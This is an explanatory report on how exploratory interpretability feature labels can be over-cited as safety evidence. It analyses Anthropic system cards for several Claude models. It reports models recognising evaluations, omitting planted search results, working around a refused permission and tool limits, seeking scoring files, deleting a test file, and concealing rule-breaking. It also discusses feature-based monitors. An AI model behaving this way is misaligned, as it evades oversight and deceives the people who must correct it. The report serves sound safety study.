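# Claim Creep: How Exploratory Feature Labels Come to Be Cited as Safety Evidence

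## What feature labels are and how a claim built on one can grow

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of one component of a neural network's internal activity. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, split a language model's activity into many such components, called features, and have other language models label each one. Examples include "Golden Gate Bridge" and "phrases related to deception and dishonesty". The labels let researchers search a collection of millions of features.

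Claim creep occurs when someone uses a label to support a stronger claim than it was made or tested for, without new tests. For example, a label written to help a researcher find features about deception might later be cited as evidence that a model does not deceive its users. Labels appear in the safety assessments that developers publish, so it matters in practice how strong a claim they can support.

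### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents each token by a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single one often rises for several unrelated topics. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, explains this with the common hypothesis that the model represents a concept as a direction in the space of all those numbers, meaning a particular mixture of them, and that it uses more directions than the list has numbers. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A feature is a direction of this kind (or sometimes a single unit) whose activity researchers treat as standing for something, such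 as a topic or a kind of behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that finds candidate directions. It learns to rewrite the model's activity x at a token as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on feature activity, λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, which keeps most features at zero most of the time. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

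This training produces a numbered list of directions without names. People named number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature only after looking at the passages that activated it.

### The dashboard

People usually see a feature on a dashboard, a page of information about it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published browsable dashboards for a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Neuronpedia, a public website that Johnny Lin created in 2023, now hosts them for dozens of models. Each dashboard shows the feature's label at the top left, along with the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the output words it makes more or less likely (Neuronpedia, *SAE Features*). Visitors can also type in new text to see whether the feature activates.

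Feature 28113 in layer 18 of an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a fair example of a labeled feature. Its label on Neuronpedia is "references to deception or misrepresentation in various contexts". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the label after an automated account triggered the process. The feature is active on about one token in a thousand. In 2025, its page had no comments, and no user had added the feature to a list.

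Another Neuronpedia page, for a feature labelled "phrases related to deception and dishonesty", is more revealing. The feature favours the output words "investigators", "regulators", "shareholders" and "Congress", which would naturally follow "misled" or "lied to" in a news story. This suggests that the feature tracks sentences reporting a deception. Nobody could tell from the label and the word list whether it does anything when the model itself misleads a user.

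### How a language model writes a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline behind Delphi, the labelling tool from the open-source research group EleutherAI. A 2026 post, *Automating interpretability with agents*, calls Delphi the current standard.

The pipeline begins by recording activations. Paulo and colleagues ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and stored which features were active where. The choice of text affects how many features fire at all. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features never fired on that sample, but only 1% never fired on a different collection closer to the SAE's training data.

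Next, the software picks 40 passages for each feature, each 32 tokens long. It can take the passages with the highest activation or sample from the whole range. Labels written from the top passages tend to be specific but to miss what the feature does when it is weakly active. Sampling across the range covers more of what the feature does but risks a label too broad to mean much.

A language model (Llama 3.1 70B in this case) then receives the passages, with the activating words marked and their strengths listed, and writes a description. From passages containing "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", it produced a label beginning "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The prompt includes a request for a concise description and the instruction "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them." This instruction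 is sensible for an index entry, but it leaves later readers unable to tell from the label how many of the 40 passages it fitted.

The remaining steps test the label. A language model sees the label and a fresh set of passages, and has to predict from the label where the feature is active. The software compares the predictions with the recorded activations and computes a label score. There are several ways to set the task:

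- In simulation, the older method, the model predicts how strong the activation is at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths.
- In detection, the model decides for each whole passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, someone has marked certain words in each passage as the activating ones, sometimes wrongly, and the model decides which passages carry the right marks.

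EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many false cases along with all the real ones. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses half the real cases, though it produces no false alarms. Simulation tends to penalize the broad label only lightly, since marking every "stop" still correlates well with where the feature fires. Detection and fuzzing penalize it more because they include negative cases, but randomly drawn negatives are often too easy to expose a label that is only slightly too broad.

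All three scores concern when a feature is active, not what it does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues call such scores correlational and built a separate score to measure a feature's effect on output. Other researchers have studied how well automatic labels do even on the correlational tests. Scoring is optional on Neuronpedia, and only some of the labels there have a score.

A newer method labels a feature directly from its direction, without using the passages. Neuronpedia reported in 2026 that a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to translate a model's activations into plain text, can do this. The site described the results as sometimes reasonable, but a proper write-up with tests was still lacking.

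### What labels cost and what they are for

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small and already old OpenAI model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. A newer estimate from Paulo and colleagues is $200 per million features. It is not quite comparable because it covers only writing the labels, while the July 2024 estimate seems to include a light round of scoring.

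Scoring a feature label carefully costs more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues put the price of scoring labels on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing. That is about $6,000 or $7,000 per million features, some thirty times the price of writing the labels. Part of the gap reflects different token prices, but scoring a label this way also takes at least 17,000 tokens of input, while writing one takes roughly 1,300 tokens of excerpts. EleutherAI's 2024 estimates had scoring slightly cheaper than writing because they were based on five test passages per feature. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between writing very many labels and testing fewer labels well, and for browsing it makes sense to write very many.

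The labels were meant for browsing. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the site's 2024 launch post, presents them under a heading that ends "for Exploration" and says they "are not currently amazing". It also says that the top activating passages can be misleading and that testing a feature on new text is a crucial part of checking one's understanding of it. The post compares the site to the shared databases of genomics, a comparison that also gives reason for caution. Neuronpedia's current home page offers a search over 50 million features and other directions by similarity to the label text. A researcher studying how a model handles deception can search for that word, get a few dozen candidates and start work on the promising ones. If a third of the labels are poor, the researcher wastes an afternoon on them.

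Hardly anyone reads most of the labels. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, counted more than 50 million explanations on the site. In its early days, Neuronpedia was a game in which players described neurons. They submitted about 10,000 descriptions, or one for every 5,000 explanations in Lin's count, and half of them outscored GPT-4's. No one publishes a count of how many machine-written labels a person has looked at, but at a minute each, one full-time reader would need about four centuries to read 50 million.

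Labels are easy to share. Every dashboard has its own link, other web pages can embed the dashboard, and chat programs generate a preview image when somebody pastes the link. This is useful in a research tool, but it also means that people can see a label without seeing the passages it is based on.

### Four levels of claim

Suppose a dashboard for a chat model lists feature 4417 under the label "deception". A language model wrote the label from forty passages, including reports of accounting fraud, scenes from a spy novel and a warning about phishing emails. The label has a good detection score on web text. Nobody has commented on the page. Someone who cites this feature could be making any of four claims.

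| Level | What the claim asserts | The sentence for feature 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The feature is worth a look | "Feature 4417 may have something to do with deception, and someone should look into it." |
| Description | The feature is active on X | "Feature 4417 is active on text about people deceiving each other." |
| Causal claim | The feature changes behaviour Y | "Strengthening feature 4417 makes the model deceive its users more often." |
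| Safety claim | The model does or does not do Z | "The model does not deceive its users." |

A label alone is enough for a lead, but a description needs a test on text that the labelling model did not see. The test must cover two properties that are easy to confuse. The first, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity, is that the topic is present when the feature is active. They measured this for a few chosen features by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activations of each. The second, sensitivity, is that the feature is active whenever the topic is present. Templeton and colleagues say they had more difficulty measuring sensitivity rigorously, and any argument based on a feature being inactive depends on it.

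Showing that a feature causes a behaviour requires an intervention, usually steering, which means adding or removing the feature's direction while the model runs and observing what changes. Templeton and colleagues rightly treat a feature's influence on behaviour as a separate question from its specificity, because a feature can track a topic without causing the behaviour of the same name.

The safety claim concerns the model, and feature 4417 is at most one piece of evidence about it. The feature's inactivity during testing is evidence that the model wasn't lying only if someone has shown that the feature activates when this model lies in similar situations. Otherwise the model may be lying through other features, or through activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports obvious examples of strategic lying that did not activate features related to deception.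 When Templeton and colleagues announced that they had found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, they also cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

These levels rank claims by how much they assert, but a claim at a higher level can be supported without first establishing the lower ones. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. A causal claim about that feature could be sound even if every description of its inputs were poor. A developer can also support a safety claim by testing behaviour directly, without mentioning any feature.

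The 2026 post *When should we trust a latent representation* similarly proposes an "evidence profile" for each feature or comparable direction, to record what claim about its meaning the available evidence justifies.

### Claim creep, wrong labels and promotion

Claim creep is a move up these levels without a new test. Suppose a researcher searches for "deception", finds feature 4417 and sends a colleague the link. The colleague, who needs a short name for it, calls it "the deception feature" in a draft. Someone summarizing the draft writes that the deception feature stayed inactive across 2,000 test conversations. The committee deciding on release then reads that internal evidence shows no sign of deception. Nobody has lied, and the sentence about the 2,000 conversations may be true. But the only test of what the feature tracks is still its detection score on web text, and the committee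 has taken that score as evidence about how the model treats its users.

Mislabeling is a separate problem from claim creep. If feature 4417 actually fires on legal vocabulary, the label "deception" is wrong, but a researcher who treats it as a lead will find that out quickly and with little effort. The committee's inference would be no better supported even if the feature did fire on text about deception. More accurate labels would therefore remove some bad inputs to risk decisions without reducing claim creep. They might even encourage it, since people have more reason to rely on labels that are usually right, though this is a guess.

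A label can also legitimately come to support a stronger claim than it did at first, as happens in most science. If the researcher shows that feature 4417 becomes active when the invented model deceives someone, and that steering the feature changes how often the model does so, the label can support a causal claim. This is promotion, and it differs from claim creep only because someone ran the test that the stronger claim needs. The final claim may be worded identically in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only by tracing the claim back to its evidence.

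This report uses "claim creep" as a descriptive phrase, which has no established meaning in interpretability. *Claim Creep* (Ehstand, 2026), a self-published glossary entry, applies it to advertising copy whose product claims come to exceed the specification as AI systems generate variations that no person checks. The older term "function creep", discussed in an AI Now Institute essay, refers to a system's drift into a new use, which at first goes unnoticed.

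The closest established idea comes from the study of citations. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped 242 papers on a disputed claim about a muscle disease to see how citation alone could build belief in it. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, use the word "transmutation" for when a hedged statement is restated as fact when cited, with no new data. They traced the figure that irrigation takes 70% of the world's freshwater withdrawals, and a similar figure for crops, and found transmutation in 9% of citation paths. In about 8%, citing papers instead added hedges to a flat statement.

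Transmutation changes how certain a claim sounds. Puy and colleagues also describe a subtler distortion, closer to the case of feature 4417, that changes what the claim is about. Some papers changed 70% of water withdrawn to 70% of water consumed, although part of the withdrawn water flows back and consumed water does not. Similarly, "active on text about deception" can turn into "active when the model deceives."

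*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers the nearest thing to a measurement of claim creep in interpretability. It grades 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording asserted. The scale runs from association through intervention to counterfactual claims, which are about what would have happened otherwise. The wording of roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The paper attributes this more to a young field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. A verb like "encodes" sounds causal to some readers and merely conventional to others. The count covers many methods besides feature labels, and it concerns how researchers write for each other, not how their claims are used in risk decisions. Still, it suggests that many claims about model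 internals already leave room for a stronger reading when they are published, before anyone outside the field has cited them.

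## How feature labels appear in published safety assessments

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that reports what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. System cards are a good place to look for claim creep because readers can often follow a label within one document, from a detailed analysis of some features to a short summary of that analysis and then to an account of the release decision. Anthropic used feature labels at length in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, published between September 2025 and April 2026.

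In 2024, Anthropic's researchers cautioned against reading much into the deception features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the labels were leads to investigate. By 2025, the company was using such labels to study a model it was about to release.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: a label that got a causal test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports what the company believed to be the first study of a leading model's internals before release. Anthropic did the study because Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during ordinary safety tests that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved after saying so. Remarks or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of its conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor, another Claude model that plays out scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. If Sonnet 4.5 also recognized tests without mentioning it, its good behaviour in them might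 not carry over to real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared a snapshot from early in post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with the finished model. For each of several sets of prompts, they ranked features by how much their activity had risen between the two. A language model labelled most of the features, and people rewrote the labels of a few that interested them. The published ranking lists ten features for each of six prompt sets. Thirteen of these sixty entries have a rewritten label, all in the four sets designed to elicit misbehaviour. The argument therefore relies on labels that a person had looked at, and not on ones like "Colons after JSON field names in schemas", which did not need checking.

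The researchers focused on four features with rewritten labels: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The first is active on false statements and made-up terms, and makes the model more likely to output "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Its activity rose more than any other feature's on a set of honeypots, artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong. The researchers measured that activity only on the prompts, so the feature could not simply have been reacting to the model's own remarks about a test. A fifth feature, relabelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", ranked first on scenarios about financial crime but is not among the features that Anthropic went on to test. Testing it may well have revealed nothing useful, but leaving it out shows that the researchers chose which rising features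 to build an explanation on.

Up to this point, Anthropic had used the labels only to report that some features to do with fakery had become more active on test scenarios. It then ran steering experiments, inhibiting ten labelled features, including the four above, and four other directions. Each of these four was computed by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another (for instance, "The following is a real scenario" from its "fictional" counterpart). On 100 honeypot prompts, the normal model never misbehaved, and it mentioned the possibility of a test more than 80% of the time. Inhibiting any of the directions made such mentions less common. Inhibiting some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions (those that go against what the developers intended) to at most 8–9%.

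Steering hard in any direction might confuse a model enough to make it misbehave, so the researchers also inhibited ten random features at the same strength as a control. Inhibiting these features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions. The effect of steering depended a lot on the scenario. It produced one or a few misaligned actions on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and none on the financial-crime scenarios. In longer conversations with the auditor, inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of bad behaviour, mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions.

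This is a case of promotion, since the steering experiments tested the causal claim that the label is now used to support. It is the fairly narrow claim that weakening this feature makes the model behave worse in some contrived scenarios. It is less clear whether the feature also explains when the model behaves well without steering. When Anthropic checked 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, the four features separated good responses from bad only weakly, though better than chance.

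One step in the reasoning still relied on what the features appeared to mean. The inhibited directions might have represented both the scenario's fakeness and ideas of right and wrong, in which case steering against them would weaken the model's ethics directly, whether or not it had recognized a test. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it less likely, partly because the features' activating texts and output words did not suggest ethical content. I would not put much weight on that for the feature that mattered most, because one of its output words is "fraud", which is as much about wrongdoing as about fakery.

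Anthropic also reported no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5, and added that its comparison of snapshots had surfaced no features related to deception or secrecy. The absence of features with such labels supports the safety claim only slightly, because a deception feature could matter without having become more active during training, and a poorly labelled one would be easy to overlook. Anthropic rightly warned that the experiments were "far from airtight".

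### Claude Opus 4.5: labels as explanations of single conversations

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 used feature labels to explain the model's behavior in particular conversations. Researchers testing earlier versions of the model had found two cases of deception by omission. In one, the automated auditor supplied invented search results reporting a scandal at Anthropic, and the model answered the user as if it had not seen them.

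Such an omission could come from a general willingness to mislead people, or it could be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material a model reads to manipulate it. Anthropic had trained the model to disregard suspicious material of this sort. The researchers therefore used an SAE with about 3 million features to see which were active during the conversation about the scandal. A feature related to prompt injection was active on the search results. One labelled "ignoring prompt injections" became active just before the answer and stayed active during it, along with one labelled "fake explanations". A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active.

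One of Anthropic's two conclusions was that the model had recognized the search results as planted, which may have led it to leave them out. Evidence other than the feature labels supports this well. The company knew what its training had rewarded, and when researchers had the model write the user's next message or a commentary on the conversation, it often described the results as fabricated.

The second conclusion, that the model internally regarded its omission as a form of concealment, depends more heavily on the labels. In 12 of 30 commentaries on the first conversation, the model raised the omission as a possible problem. This shows that the model can identify the omission as a possible problem in retrospect, but not that it did so while answering. A steering test of "holding back one's true thoughts" could have helped, but Anthropic reported none. Anthropic did find the same combination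 of features in other training transcripts, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

In its summary, Anthropic attributes both omissions to the training against prompt injection, not to a broader tendency to mislead users about these topics. It cites interpretability as part of the support for this safety claim. But the feature readings come from only one of the two conversations. For the other, the interpretability evidence consists of the model's own commentaries and simulated user messages. The explanation may be correct for both, since the training data also supports it, but a reader of the summary would probably assume that features were examined in both conversations.

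Anthropic labelled one feature "fraud/deception". It was active on descriptions of scams, especially those involving a false identity, and it made the output words "fake", "false" and "disguise" more likely. It was also active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic described this as the model conflating roleplay with deception. It suggested a benign explanation, that the model was checking whether the roleplay might be deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary, but could not rule out that the model really regarded the roleplay as deceptive.

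A simpler possibility is that the label is too narrow. A feature for pretending to be someone else would be active on both scams and harmless roleplay, and would naturally promote the word "disguise". In that case the model is not confusing the two. The commentaries Anthropic collected do not show which explanation is right, because a model asked to analyse a roleplay can mention deception in either case. In the summary, the model "appeared to conflate" roleplay with fraud or deception "to some degree". These hedges express doubt about how far the model conflates the two, but not about the label itself. Anthropic's practical advice, to take care when training models to play human roles, would have few downsides even if the label were wrong.

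Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic treated labels only as leads. It listed features that had become more or less active during training, such as "Narrative storytelling prose", and said the significance of these trends was unclear. It also mentioned a feature that makes the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely in the output but is active on formatting marks, apparently random pieces of images and parts of the sentence in which Claude introduces itself. Anthropic did not call this feature "loyalty", as anyone labelling it from its output words would have, and drew no conclusion from it.

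In the steering experiments on Opus 4.5, as with Sonnet 4.5, inhibiting features and other directions related to evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. This time, however, inhibiting random features had a similar though weaker effect. Anthropic concluded that some of the increase came from the disturbance itself rather than from reduced evaluation awareness. Its summary states that evaluation awareness "was not masking bad behavior to a significant degree", which fairly describes these results.

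### Claude Mythos Preview: features as a monitor during training

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to search for trouble in large numbers of transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, sets out the method:

1. The researchers started from a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored.
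2. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for these concepts. In such a pair, one text shows the concept and a similar text does not. The researchers used the pairs to identify the SAE features that corresponded to each concept, and added some features that had stood out in individual transcripts.
3. From time to time during post-training, they sampled transcripts and calculated the highest activation of the features in each one.
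4. They flagged a transcript if this value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a reference set.
5. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for instance because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
6. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and reviewed the most concerning ones by hand.

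The second step makes this method quite different from searching a website for features labelled "deception". A feature selected with contrastive pairs has to respond to the presence of the concept in otherwise similar texts, a test that a feature with a dashboard label may not have passed. The test is still at the description level, because it concerns what the feature responds to. The researchers also added features from individual transcripts, which may not have been tested this way.

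The later steps are necessary because the threshold flags many ordinary transcripts. It is set so that about 1% of them exceed it for any one feature. If a monitor tracked 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but a flag alone would still be weak evidence. The fifth step directly addresses the difference between text about deception and deception by the model.

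Anthropic published case studies of three of the episodes the monitor found. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked for files about how its task would be scored. In another, features related to stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model worked around a limit on its tools. In both cases, the labels were useful as leads because they directed attention to a transcript where a reviewer could read the behaviour.

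The label has a larger role in the third episode. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered doing this. Anthropic worried that training on such an episode could, in principle, teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". But emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, and the evidence that the model represented it as wrong is the feature and its label.

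Anthropic does not report how many transcripts the monitor flagged, how many it discarded or how much misconduct it missed. The case studies show that such a monitor can find real problems, which is all Anthropic claimed for them. Anthropic also said that it sometimes fixed training problems found this way but never used feature activity directly as a training signal. Avoiding this matters because a model trained to keep a deception feature inactive might learn to do so while still deceiving, which would make the feature useless as a warning.

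### What the model knew when it broke the rules

The clearest case of claim creep in these cards concerns a few incidents in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and then tried to hide it. In the opening summary, Anthropic describes three of them and says that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the episodes, indicating that the model versions involved "were aware their actions were deceptive".

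The detailed analysis draws a more cautious conclusion about one of the three episodes. An automated safety check refused the model a wider set of permissions, and the model agreed that the refusal was appropriate but tried to get around it. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a system that turns a model's internal activity into sentences, and its output described the workaround as legitimate. They concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, but not that the model "thinks circumvention is wrong".

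The summary attributes awareness of deception to the model in an episode where the researchers declined to do so. No further test supports the stronger claim. The labels are accurate as far as anyone knows, and the analysis is careful, but the claim became stronger when the summary described three episodes in one sentence. Outsiders can notice the difference only because Anthropic published both versions in the same document.

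The summary is better supported for the other two episodes, mainly because of what the model wrote. In one it reasoned openly about how to keep its answer from looking suspiciously precise, and in the other it called its own plan "sneaky". The features are consistent with these statements but add little to them. Labels used as evidence of awareness often have this problem. They are most convincing when awareness is already clear from the text, and they are hard to interpret when the text is ambiguous, as in the permissions episode.

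In its list of key findings, Anthropic makes a broader version of the claim, that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". The analysis behind this finding used various early versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic warns may not fully represent the final one, but the finding itself refers only to "the model". "Often" is also hard to interpret, because the researchers were studying transcripts in which something had already gone wrong. To judge whether an active "policy violation" feature reveals awareness, a reader would want to know how often the same feature is active when the model follows the rules.

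In part of this work, the researchers went beyond labels and ran steering experiments on features, emotion-related directions and personality-related directions. They found that some reliably changed how often the model took destructive actions. The results did not always match the labels. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" could make the model refuse to continue. They also found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a causal claim tested on one version of a model may need testing again on the next.

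### What it means when a feature stays silent

In one of the cover-up episodes in the Mythos Preview card, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw an answer it was not supposed to see. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the mistake was accidental.

In another training episode, the model deleted a test file that was in its way. The activation verbalizer's output mentioned grading on roughly 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Here they trusted the verbalizer and suspected the SAE was at fault, perhaps because it was too small to have learned the feature.

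Each judgement is reasonable on its own. The accident explanation fits the rest of the transcript, and a signal that recurs over so many tokens deserves some trust. But if an SAE can lack a feature for awareness of a grader, it can also lack one for whatever would have been active during a deliberate search. The second episode is therefore a good reason to give little weight to the absence of relevant active features in the first, and equally little to the missing deception features in the Sonnet 4.5 study.

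### Evaluation awareness without feature labels

Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview come from the activation verbalizer, though they resemble results that feature labels might produce. The researchers first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then applied the verbalizer at the point just before each of the model's replies and graded its output for signs that the model took the situation to be an evaluation. They separately graded the replies for open mentions of a test.

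| What Anthropic counted | Share showing evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in automated audits | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Conversation branches in automated audits | 28.7% (unspoken awareness only) |
| Whole audit investigations | More than half |
| Single turns in internal use of Claude Code | About 0.3% (seven of about 2,700) |

A conversation branch is a conversation as the model sees it. One investigation can contain several branches because the auditor can go back and try something else. Anthropic's summary says the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of "transcripts". That figure matches the share of branches, but the share of whole investigation transcripts is above half. Branches may be the fairer unit, since some investigations end with a debriefing that openly discusses evaluation. Still, calling branches "transcripts" matters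 because Anthropic then says the rate is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

The figures also depend on the accuracy of the verbalizer, which Anthropic says can invent details. As a check, the researchers built a probe, a direction computed from prompts that presented a situation as a test and prompts that did not. Its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's. The low rate in internal use is more reassuring because it suggests the method does not find evaluation awareness everywhere. But Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in higher-stakes conversations than in these coding sessions.

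The researchers again used steering to test whether evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. With Sonnet 4.5 they had inhibited both labelled features and directions computed from paired prompts. With an early version of Mythos Preview they inhibited only three paired-prompt directions, and compared them with random directions of the same kind. Inhibiting the three directions led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse, though the rate stayed below that of the previous Claude models without steering. Such an experiment uses no automatic labels. The researchers know what each direction is meant to represent because they chose the prompts, but it may also represent something else.

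### Labels and the decisions to deploy

None of the three cards cites a feature label as a reason to release or withhold a model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a set of security and deployment safeguards, and cited the results of automated capability tests in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and autonomous research as the reason for that choice. The card's abstract says that the testing described in the card informed the deployment, but the account of the decision process does not mention features.

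Interpretability was more closely tied to a risk judgement for Opus 4.5. Anthropic again based the release on capabilities, and decided that the model had not reached the level of autonomy at which its policy would require an argument about misalignment. It added that it could make such an argument if necessary, largely from the evidence in the system card. An obvious objection was that the model often reasoned about being tested. Anthropic replied that this did not substantially undermine its ability to assess risk, because it was using interpretability more and its evaluations had improved. The most relevant interpretability evidence for that reply comes from steering experiments with random controls, so the judgement was based on more than labels.

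Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. It separately rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It explained that rating in a supplementary risk update, so readers cannot tell from the system card alone whether feature labels contributed to it.

An earlier decision about the same model did draw on its internals. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview in tools that let it act on the company's systems, Anthropic held it back for a 24-hour alignment review. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments, including a version of the automated audit in which steering suppressed evaluation awareness. Research leaders reviewed the combined recommendation and lifted the block. None of the assessments Anthropic lists consisted of reading feature labels. The review missed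 the most concerning behaviour, which was discovered only during monitored internal use. Researchers then used the features to explain what had happened.

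## Tests of whether automatic labels describe features accurately

In Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, people rewrote the labels that the study's argument depended on. Hardly anyone reads most other labels, so their usefulness depends on how often the language model that writes them gets them right. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with results ranging from encouraging to very poor.

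### Checking labels by hand

In a 2026 post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed labels from Delphi, which they call the current standard, for the first 50 features of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They checked whether each label covered most of the feature's activations, was short, held up on edge cases, had clear boundaries and mentioned any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria. Because the sample is small, the true failure rate for this SAE could easily be anywhere between 26% and 52%.

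The failures were of four kinds:

- Seven labels were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates the feature, although the feature seemed to be mainly about which word comes next.
- Two were simply wrong. One read "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One of them took 89 words to describe a pattern that needed 14.

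The long labels are only a nuisance, and a researcher who follows up a wrong label will probably notice the error soon. The 14 labels in the first two groups are more of a problem for safety work because they are partly right, which gives a reader little reason to doubt them.

A larger check had a much worse result. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the Neuronpedia labels of 200 random features, from an SAE for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with the passages that activate those features most. For 155 of the features, the passages had no coherent pattern, so no short label could have been right. Of the other 45 labels, 23 were accurate, which is 11.5% of the full sample.

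Meng and colleagues made this preliminary check to decide whether they could train a model on Neuronpedia's labels, and they give few details of how they judged coherence. The SAE also had about 262,000 features, compared with 16,000 in the one Parkhamchuk and Payne used. I wouldn't take either study's result as typical of labels in general. The gap between the results suggests that a failure rate from one SAE is a poor guide to the rate in another, and that anyone who cites an unchecked label needs a figure for the SAE it came from.

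### Why careful labels can score badly

Putting more work into each label did not produce higher scores in one test. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could write new test passages, steer the model and revise its label based on the results. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6% across three kinds of label score, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, at least 2,000 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing one label.

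Interpretability researchers then labelled the same features by hand, using Neuronpedia's dashboards, new prompts and steering. They averaged only 67.6%, and had the best score on just one feature. (The post's summary gives 58% for the experts against 82% and 84% for the two automated methods. The 58% is the experts' detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three scores, so the gap looks larger than it is.)

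The experts' labels seem to have scored lower partly because the experts were careful. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and got a detection score of 97.5%. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of activations, are much noisier. A label that covers the weaker ones needs qualifications, which the judging model has trouble applying. For another feature, the expert's label scored about 30%, well below chance, although it had held up in manual tests. Such a low score might also mean that the expert had misunderstood the feature.

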